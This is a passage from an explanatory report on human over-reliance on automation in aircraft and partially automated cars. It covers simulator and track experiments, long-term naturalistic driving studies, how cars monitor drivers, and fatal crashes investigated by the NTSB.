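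Crews routinely deal with smaller failures. Chandra and colleagues cite safety audits in which malfunctions threatened the management of the flight path on 20% of normal flights. Suppose one flight in a million ended in an accident and every accident began with such a malfunction. Then 199,999 of every 200,000 flights with a malfunction would end without an accident. This shows how misleading it is to count only the cases where crews fail, but it doesn't give a value for p, because many of those malfunctions would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them.

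Pilots' own incident reports describe much worse performance. In a 2003 study of 107 reports about abnormal events, only 25 described a situation the crew had handled well. Pilots are more likely to write a report after something goes badly or teaches them a lesson, so this share is also weak evidence about p. The same study found that crews generally resolved the emergencies they had trained for and felt unprepared for the rest, which agrees with Casner's experiment.

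Experience seems to help pilots respond well. Chandra and colleagues reviewed five accidents in detail, including the Hudson ditching and the 2010 Qantas A380 flight on which an engine broke apart. They judged that the experienced crews made well-timed and effective decisions, but acknowledge that such judgements are partly speculative. The FAA chose the accidents they reviewed.

NASA tried to measure pilots' contribution to safety by experiment. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2017) cite the familiar statistic that flight crews are a causal factor in more than 60% of fatal accidents to large airliners, but say that nobody has comparable figures for the accidents that crews prevent. They varied the number of pilots in a certified 737-800 simulator, during routine flying and during failures, and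 compared the results. They used different pilots for each crew size.

The airspeed failure was a demanding test because pilots have to notice that an instrument is wrong, which took airline pilots nearly twice as long as test pilots in Zheng's experiment. The design can show how much a second pilot adds, because the only planned difference between the groups is crew size, but measuring how much pilots contribute altogether would require a comparison with an aircraft that had no pilot.

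### Could one pilot fly alone in cruise?

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that, on long flights, one pilot could fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, so that airlines would need fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says any such change must maintain at least the current level of safety. It commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether that is possible.

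Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. They drew on existing research, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Their conclusion does not bind EASA.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes an experiment on sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. The crews arrived at three in the morning and flew a simulated A320. The first officer went to sleep in the cockpit at half past six. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. Two other crews completed the planned two and a half hours of rest and faced the same fire 40 minutes afterwards.

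The three woken crews dealt with the fire as fast as the two rested ones. This is weak evidence that being woken makes no difference, because a comparison this small would miss all but a very large effect. The researchers had wanted ten crews to fly both versions but could not recruit them. One of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, and the captain had to handle the fire alone. With only three pilots, the true rate of such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

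The captains reported more fatigue and boredom while alone than before or after, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start probably contributed, but long-haul crews also fly through the night.

In the other experiment, crews in an A350 simulator had to deal with a passenger who became steadily more ill and with the loss of two hydraulic systems. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) used a procedure that barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. The resting pilots had not slept but had waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and they came back about two minutes after the call.

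Most participants had difficulty following the 15-minute rule, and several called it unrealistic, especially if the returning pilot was the captain. Niedermeier and Buch say that too few people took part to estimate how often any hazard would occur. But the test did show that a safety case can't simply assume a captain will stay idle for 15 minutes while a colleague deals with a double hydraulic failure.

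The final report compares what a second pilot does now with what might replace that pilot.

| Task of the second pilot | With two pilots in the cockpit | With one pilot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is incapacitated | About 90 seconds on average in a simulator study | Sensors less reliable than a colleague, or periodic checks by cabin crew |
| Catching mistakes | Continuous cross-checking | Self-checking, with automatic checks for some predictable tasks |
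| Helping in an emergency | Available at once | Possibly impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking |

The 90-second figure comes from a 1971 study in which one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated and the other took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, an incapacitated pilot would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, even if the attendant always recognised the problem. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) agrees that sensors for detecting incapacitation are either unavailable or not reliable enough.

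The A350 experiment also produced an example of the second task. During the medical emergency, one pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable airport for the diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. We can't estimate an error rate from a single case, but it shows the kind of mistake that a second pilot can help catch.

Zon and Roelen's conclusion that equal safety has not been demonstrated does not prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the new cockpit systems, so they could not judge how well those systems would support a lone pilot. ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025) nevertheless cites their conclusion as support for keeping two pilots on every flight deck at all times. Both ALPA, the largest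 pilots' union, and the manufacturers have an interest in the outcome. But the burden of proof falls on those who want to remove a safeguard, and on that point the union's position is stronger.

In January 2025, months before the final report, EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025) in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. The agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Much of that research will have to involve pilots who are asleep when the emergency begins. Testers have woken only three pilots so far, and they would need 59 successes with no failures to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of woken pilots can do their job.

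## When do operators rely on automation too much, and can a test detect it?

Even an alert pilot may not check the autopilot. After many uneventful hours, operators may look for failures less often, or see a problem and wait for the automation to deal with it. This over-reliance raises p, the operator's failure rate. It is hard to detect in a test because an over-reliant operator performs well until the automation fails.

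### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance, though people often call both "trust". Trust is an attitude: the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged or pressing the button that a decision aid recommends. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and operators' confidence in their own skill. Operators may also trust an automated system and still do the task by hand because setting up the automation takes too long.

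A person's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

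An operator's trust in automation can be right on average but badly wrong in a critical situation. Suppose a car follows other traffic almost perfectly but often fails to recognise a stationary object. A driver who considers it "fairly reliable" may trust it too little in ordinary traffic and far too much when a broken-down van blocks the lane. Lee and See therefore look for specificity, meaning that trust differs between the automation's functions and changes with the situation. They also look for resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust.

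### When the automation misses something or gives wrong advice

An operator makes an omission error by missing a problem that an automated aid failed to report, and a commission error by following the aid's wrong recommendation despite evidence to the contrary. "Automation bias" covers both errors, while "complacency" usually means checking the automation too little.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation, forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every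 ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people working with a constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than people working with a changing one.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A test for over-reliance therefore has to include the operators' other work, because a supervisor who only has to watch one display for fifteen minutes in a simulator will probably look dependable whatever the design.

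Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. It compared people with and without an aid on the same events. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. These participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

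| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 59% noticed | 97% noticed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 65% obeyed | No instruction to obey |

People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 9 of the 39 people in that analysis obeyed all six. Skitka counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, but required the right button for a correct response. This may be why the unaided group appears to have done better on those six events than on the other 88.

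In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs missed no fewer unannounced events. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events, or 31%. If two people had each missed 31% independently, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were not watching full time, but real co-pilots don't watch full time either.

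Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, found the same two kinds of error in pilots of aircraft with electronic displays as in laboratory students, who have little at stake and know much less about their system. Lee and See also cite an experiment in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

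Mosier and colleagues tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, so the pattern is weak evidence that an airline could reduce errors by stressing accountability.

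### Does more automation make failures worse?

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments to find out what happens as automation takes over more of a task. They ranked automation by degree, which rises as automation moves from gathering information to analysing it, then to choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree also rises when automation does more of the work within a stage.

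With a higher degree of automation, people did better in routine operation, but when the automation failed, they did worse and knew less about their situation. These losses were greatest when the automation chose actions rather than only interpreting information. An aid that only points out a hazard therefore seems to leave people better prepared for its failures than one that also decides how to avoid it.

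These results support Bainbridge's argument that p rises as people have less to do, but they do not give a value of p for any particular car or aircraft. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems are different in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study them directly instead of deducing their behaviour from general findings. This is a good objection to using a number from the meta-analysis, and a reason to test people with the system they will actually use.

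### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Skitka's participants may have missed events because they were not looking at the right gauge. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that drivers can look directly at a hazard and still not act. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested 106 company employees on a track, excluding anyone who developed driving automation. Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a car that drove almost flawlessly as it followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a balloon car or a full garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

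In the first experiment, the test car braked by itself. The 30 drivers received short instructions to supervise it but got no reminders if they stopped supervising. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around the obstacle.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor warned of the obstacle. These drivers got reminders if they looked away too long or too often. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. The other 60 had attended a class about a week earlier on the situations in which they would have to act. Nevertheless, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle.

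In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used video of these 76 drivers to time each step of their response. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Everyone who avoided the obstacle began to steer at least a second before reaching it.

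Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Among the 60 drivers who had attended the class, 9 of the 30 who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to. The two groups also started steering at about the same time.

Drivers' expectations explain the crashes. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had thought the car would act. One driver was about to steer around the garbage bag but held back, believing that the car would do it. Half an hour of smooth driving had apparently influenced drivers more than the instructions had.

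These results seriously undermine the use of gaze as proof of readiness. Eye tracking can show that the obstacle was in the driver's view, but not whether the driver expects the car to avoid it. A driver who is waiting for the car to steer may look at the same garbage bag for as long as one who understands the danger.

Gaze is still useful as a warning sign. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. A driver who looks away a lot is probably at higher risk, though looking ahead at a given moment does not make a driver safe.

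The 28% is not an estimate of p for ordinary owners. With 76 drivers, the true rate for similar people in the same test could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. Some drivers who crashed said hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and a safety driver sat in the back, so people may have been more passive than they would be on a motorway. On the other hand, most owners get less instruction and may have had months instead of minutes to learn to trust the car. The experiments also had no group that drove by hand, so they cannot show how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without the automation.

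A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, does include manual driving. People who supervised the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. But they were not consistently slower to look at the hazards. The only significant delay in looking was for a pedestrian who never became a danger, and the researchers suspected it was due to chance. The delay in manoeuvring therefore seems to arise mainly between seeing a hazard and acting on it, as it did on Volvo's track.

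Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on level 2 driving as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, but this result was not consistent across the literature. Drivers who look away no more than usual might still respond too late.

### Scoring reliance when the automation is right and when it is wrong

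A single accuracy score can hide over-reliance. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and an operator who rejects a wrong one always does the right thing instead. Four operators might use the aid as follows.

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90 |
| B | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
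| C | 87 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 95 |
| D | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 82 |

Operators A and B both make 90 correct decisions, but A relies on the automation too much and B too little. A follows all the wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 100%. B rejects 10 of the 90 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 11%. Training operators to be more sceptical might help A but would make B worse.

Operator D follows 90% of the aid's right advice and 90% of its wrong advice, so D would do better by following all of it, as A does. D's 90% rate matches the aid's reliability, but that match doesn't show good calibration. C makes the most correct decisions because C can usually tell when the aid is wrong.

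The same scoring can be applied to Skitka's data. Her aided participants showed little under-reliance, failing to respond correctly to only 6% of the events the aid announced correctly. But they over-relied on it heavily, missing 41% of the events it didn't announce and following 65% of its wrong instructions.

Even so, the aided group got more responses right overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68. It gained 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost 6.2 on the 12 it got wrong. If people kept relying on the aid to the same degree, it would lower their overall score once it made errors on more than about 20% of events. Even at its actual reliability, it would do net harm if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. In a cockpit, where a missed fire is far more serious than a late radio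 call, a designer could easily improve the average score while making the aircraft less safe.

To measure over-reliance precisely, testers need many cases in which the automation is wrong. C's two errors in ten are compatible with a true over-reliance rate of 3% to 56%. Most of the failures must be the first that a participant sees, so each of these needs a new participant, because repeated failures put operators on their guard. In Skitka's main experiment, the aid made a mistake about every five and a half minutes, far more often than a usable autopilot would. If over-reliance grows as failures become rarer, the people in her experiment may have relied on the aid less than real operators would.

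### What can questionnaires, gaze and injected failures reveal?

The most familiar way to measure trust is to ask people about it. In a widely used questionnaire published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, participants rate their agreement with 12 statements about a system on a seven-point scale, including statements that the system is reliable and that they are wary of it. The questionnaire is inexpensive, and researchers can use it to track changes in a person's attitude during a test, but it does not measure what the person will do when a particular failure occurs.

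Stated beliefs about automation can be misleading. Skitka's participants thought, on average, that the aid announced events reliably 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those estimates suggest that they trusted it too little, yet they missed many of the events it failed to announce. Lee and See describe a similarly puzzling result from Singh and colleagues, in which people whose general attitudes to automation marked them as prone to complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

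Trust ratings looked much more informative in the Volvo experiments. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 21 of the 46 drivers with high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust or the four with a neutral rating did. But drivers gave these ratings after the event. Someone who hit the garbage bag may report high trust to explain why they did nothing, and someone who had to swerve may report low trust because they have just learned that the car would not avoid it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim that trust caused the crashes.

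The Volvo ratings concerned one specific situation, whereas Singh's measure concerned automation in general, which may partly explain why their results differed so much. Before a failure, testers could ask drivers whether the car would brake for a stationary object, then check whether the answers predict who crashes. But asking the question may make drivers think about stationary objects.

Interviews after a failure can also be inaccurate. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" signs of a problem that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. If a pilot reports checking the engine instruments before shutting down an engine, testers should compare that account with the recordings.

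Eye trackers and logs can record how often an operator checks a display, so testers don't have to rely on the operator's memory or cause a failure to collect the data. Testers can also follow a gradual decline in checking over several hours. However, the Volvo experiments showed that a person can watch closely without understanding that it is time to act. Testers also need a standard for how much checking is enough.

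An injected failure provides the most direct evidence, because it shows whether the operator recovers. As with takeover quality, testers need a baseline without automation before they blame over-reliance for a poor response. They should include both failures that the automation does not report and wrong advice, since an operator who copes with one may not cope with the other. Questionnaires and gaze data can help explain why operators failed, but they cannot replace the failure test as a source for p.

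### Is checking less often a mistake?

Some researchers object to calling infrequent checking complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often an ideal operator would check. Even an ideal operator would miss some failures, because they can't watch every display at once and should look least often at whatever hardly ever fails. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues fits this view, since people detected failures well when they had no other task to attend to.

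In a simple model where a watchful driver catches every failure, watching is worthwhile when λ × L is greater than v. Here λ is again the failure rate per hour, L is the loss from a failure that nobody catches, and v is the value to the driver of an hour free from watching. Suppose that the car needs the driver to intervene once every 10,000 hours and that the driver would pay $5 for an hour free to read. The break-even loss is then $50,000, so watching is well worthwhile if the typical failure kills somebody, but not if it dents a bumper.

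Watching might prevent only 72% of the losses, judging by the share of Volvo drivers who avoided the obstacle. The break-even loss would then rise to about $69,000. A person who doubts their ability to step in therefore has less reason to watch.

Drivers do not know λ, which weakens this defence of infrequent checking. If failures occur at random, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/t. Half an hour without a failure, as in the Volvo experiments, is therefore compatible with up to six failures an hour. Even 300 hours without a failure does not rule out a rate of one every 100 hours. Without better evidence from the manufacturer, a driver is not justified in relaxing after a smooth first trip.

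Drivers also do not bear all the harm from a missed failure. A passenger, a cyclist or someone in another car may be hurt, so the amount of checking that suits the driver may be too little for everyone else. The system can be unsafe even when the driver's behaviour is understandable. For a safety assessment, p is the same whether people missed the failure out of laziness or after a sensible decision about where to look.

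The cause matters more when designers choose a remedy. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can lead people to misunderstand these errors and respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Skitka's follow-up experiment supports this warning. People who learned about both kinds of error obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for people with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Neither telling people that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one significantly reduced either error.

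Letting the automation's limits show might reduce overreliance. Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers would probably steer more often and trust the car less if it kept to its lane less precisely. This would resemble the changing automation that kept people alert in 1993. But a manufacturer that deliberately makes a car steer worse increases λ to reduce p, so it would have to show that λp falls.

Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either stop depending on the driver or make it unmistakable to drivers that they must take an active part. The written instructions, class, attention reminders and rule about holding the wheel were all attempts at the second option, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed.

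## How does drivers' behaviour change after weeks or months of use?

Half an hour of smooth driving on Volvo's test track changed what drivers expected of the car. Over months of use, owners learn how the car handles their commute, how long it lets them keep their hands off the wheel, and that reading a message usually has no bad consequences. A one-hour test measures people before they have learned most of this, and while they know somebody is watching.

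Researchers call such changes behavioural adaptation. A short test can suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. In one month-long trial, two groups of new users at first spent less time on distracting tasks with the automation on than when they drove by hand, but by the second half of the month they spent more. An hour-long test on the first day might have suggested that automation makes people more careful.

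### How naturalistic studies work

In a naturalistic study, researchers fit cars with cameras and recorders and let people drive them wherever they normally go. Analysts then note from the video where the driver is looking, what their hands are doing and whether the automation is on. In the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, 120 drivers each borrowed one of ten instrumented cars for four weeks. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a larger programme run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 122 participants and 511,000 miles of driving.

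These studies observe ordinary, unscripted trips, but they have serious limits as evidence about p. Participants volunteer, and those who drive their own cars have also chosen to buy the automation. Drivers decide when to switch it on, often on easy roads, so a difference between automated and manual driving may come from the road.

Crashes are also too rare for a study to measure their rate directly. A study might record 12,000 miles of automated driving without a crash, but that result would be compatible with a rate as high as one crash every 4,000 miles. Researchers therefore measure things that probably make a crash more likely, such as long glances away from the road. From these measures they can infer that p is probably rising, but they can't calculate its value.

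### What changes in a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, worked with MIT on several month-long trials. In one, researchers lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a level 2 system that also steers (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). They counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than in manual driving.

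*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed this group again (group A) and added two more. The table gives the share of motorway driving time each group spent on tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
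| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction while using Pilot Assist more than tripled. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the start, and this hardly changed. The groups differed in several ways, and nobody can now separate the effects. Volvo dealers updated the software between groups, after which the steering stayed on in places where it had previously switched off. Training for groups A and B emphasised what the system could not do, while group C's training emphasised its benefits. Group C also drove more than twice as much as either group A or group B.

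The figures for groups A and B also come from very little driving. For the last two weeks, the analysts had only 1.0 hour of Pilot Assist use from group A and 0.6 hours from group B, so group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people. The increase was statistically significant in group B but narrowly missed significance in group A. The analysts had 26 hours of Pilot Assist driving from group C over the month, so its high and steady level of distraction is the best-measured result in the study.

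A single simulator session could contain more automated driving than the analysts had from a typical driver in group A or B for the whole month. However, the drivers in the trial were on familiar roads, with their own phones and no experimenter beside them, and a longer simulator session would not reproduce those conditions.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, an MIT study of another level 2 system, used 290 occasions on which drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on a motorway when nothing critical was happening. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The most frequent were glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard that had nothing to do with driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels 63 metres. Glances at the road lasted about as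 long as in manual driving, so drivers did not compensate by watching the road for longer between glances away.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* examined whether drivers' attention fades the longer Autopilot stays on. Among 16 Tesla owners, glances down and towards the centre of the dashboard increased immediately after they engaged it, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. This looks more like a habit owners bring to each trip than a gradual loss of vigilance during it. If so, testers who cannot wait a month could recruit experienced owners and might see adapted behaviour within minutes, though they would still have to get those owners to behave as they do when alone.

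### Drivers who stay attentive or compensate

Other results are more reassuring. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, trained 30 people who had never used vehicle automation and lent them level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. Before and after the loan, the drivers did a detection response task, in which they responded to a simple signal while driving. Slower responses suggest that the road is taking up more of a driver's attention.

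The results suggested that drivers at first paid more attention to the road with the automation on than when driving manually, perhaps because they were supervising an unfamiliar machine. After six weeks, they paid significantly less attention with the automation on than they had at the start, but only on the easier stretch of motorway.

On their own trips, participants used the automation more than 70% of the time but were less likely to use it when driving was demanding. They did more unrelated tasks as the weeks passed, and the car warned them more often. But unrelated tasks also increased during manual driving, so Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers may have become more comfortable multitasking in those cars. Without the manual comparison, researchers could have attributed the whole increase to the automation.

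Using automation mainly on easier roads protects drivers only from dangers they can foresee. An uncommon hazard, such as a stationary car, can still surprise them on a quiet motorway at night, where relaxing seems reasonable. Drivers' choice of roads also makes crash statistics harder to interpret, because automation used mainly on easy roads will have fewer crashes per mile even if it doesn't improve safety.

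Wang and Zhou provide a different kind of evidence that drivers supervise. Their dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models, recorded with equipment based on openpilot, the driver assistance software of the company Comma. Drivers took over from both Comma's software and car makers' own systems. Wang and Zhou reviewed the video and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following traffic, not turning off or stopping at a light.

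In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, so these drivers were watching well enough to decide for themselves that they needed to step in. But taking over did not end the danger at once. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off, and in 78.5% of these the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

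Many of these drivers had installed an enthusiast's device and contributed their own recordings, so they may be unusually interested in how automation behaves. The collection is also built from takeovers, so it omits cases where a driver should have acted and did nothing, and it cannot be used to estimate p.

### Google's employee trial

Google ran into the problem of adaptation in the early 2010s, when it let employees from outside its self-driving project commute on motorways in cars that drove themselves. The volunteers agreed to watch the road the whole time and knew that cameras were recording them. A 2015 company progress report described one who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a way to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, told reporters in 2017 that others had napped or put on make-up.

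The company concluded that it should not rely on a person to take over, and set out to build cars that would not need one. The public accounts of the trial are anecdotes, without rates or a comparison with manual driving, so they cannot show how common such behaviour was. They are still useful evidence, because the drivers were employees who had promised to pay attention and knew about the cameras, and ordinary customers have less reason to behave well.

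Google's choice removes p from the calculation for the person in the car, but the automation must then handle every situation in which a driver would have intervened successfully. Most car makers kept the driver and added equipment to monitor them.

### How cars monitor their drivers

Cars infer attention from signals that usually accompany it, because they cannot measure it directly. The oldest method uses a sensor in the steering column or wheel to detect torque, the slight turning force of a hand. Some cars have a wheel that senses touch. Others use a camera to estimate where the driver's eyes or head are directed. When the signal suggests that the driver has stopped supervising, the car gives a warning, which becomes more insistent if the driver does not respond.

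Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to these warnings in *Finding windows of opportunity*. Fourteen drivers with no experience of such systems each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, and together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot relied on steering torque. It first showed a text message and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, it added a tone, then two tones, and finally a continuous tone while the car slowed down. Autopilot was then unavailable for the rest of the trip, a restriction called a lockout.

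| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings only, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Escalated warnings fell by 64% in a month, which shows that drivers learned to respond before the car made a noise. First-stage warnings, however, became 26% more frequent. Around them, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks, and the share spent on unrelated activities rose by 9 points. Drivers had learned how long they could disengage before the warnings escalated, and Mueller and colleagues call these gaps "windows of opportunity". A manufacturer that looked only at escalated warnings would report an improvement and miss the increase in disengagement.

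Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.6 seconds on average to put one back after a warning, and this did not change much over the month. But by the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the warning ended. They were touching the wheel to satisfy the sensor, and in 3% of cases they used a knee or another part of the body.

The sensor also failed to detect some hands that were on the wheel. Drivers already had at least one hand there before 52% of the first-stage warnings, but presumably were not turning the wheel. The warning was meant to restore attention, but because the message appeared on the central screen, drivers looked at the road less while it was showing (56% of the time, compared with 77% just before).

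All 16 lockouts happened to four of the 14 drivers, and one of them had 12. If a few people disengage for long periods, they may contribute most of p, and a trial with 14 participants could easily include none of them. Lockouts became rarer, and the driver with 12 got quicker at responding to them, so the penalty may work on the people who need it most.

Nobody drove with the warnings switched off, so this study cannot show how drivers would have behaved without them. Mueller and colleagues also examined only the seconds around each warning and did not measure attention over whole trips. They do not know whether behaviour had settled by the fourth week. They suggest earlier warnings that escalate faster, and a system that becomes stricter with drivers who repeatedly trigger warnings, but they have not yet tested either idea.

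Cameras close some of these gaps because they can detect when a driver with a knee on the wheel is looking away from the road. Two fatal crashes exposed gaps in camera monitoring too.

### What crash investigations add

Crash investigators can study failures that naturalistic studies are too small to capture. Between 2017 and 2020, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published reports on several fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Reagan and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that inattention played a major role. One of the crashes happened in Mountain View, California, in 2018, when Autopilot steered a Tesla into a motorway barrier while the driver was probably playing a game on a phone.

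NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es in early 2024. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors their faces.

In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been looking repeatedly at the car's screen. In Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stationary cars and killed both of their drivers. The Ford's driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the car before the impact.

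In both crashes, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. The Volvo track experiments used almost the same situation, so the crashes show that those experiments represented a real danger.

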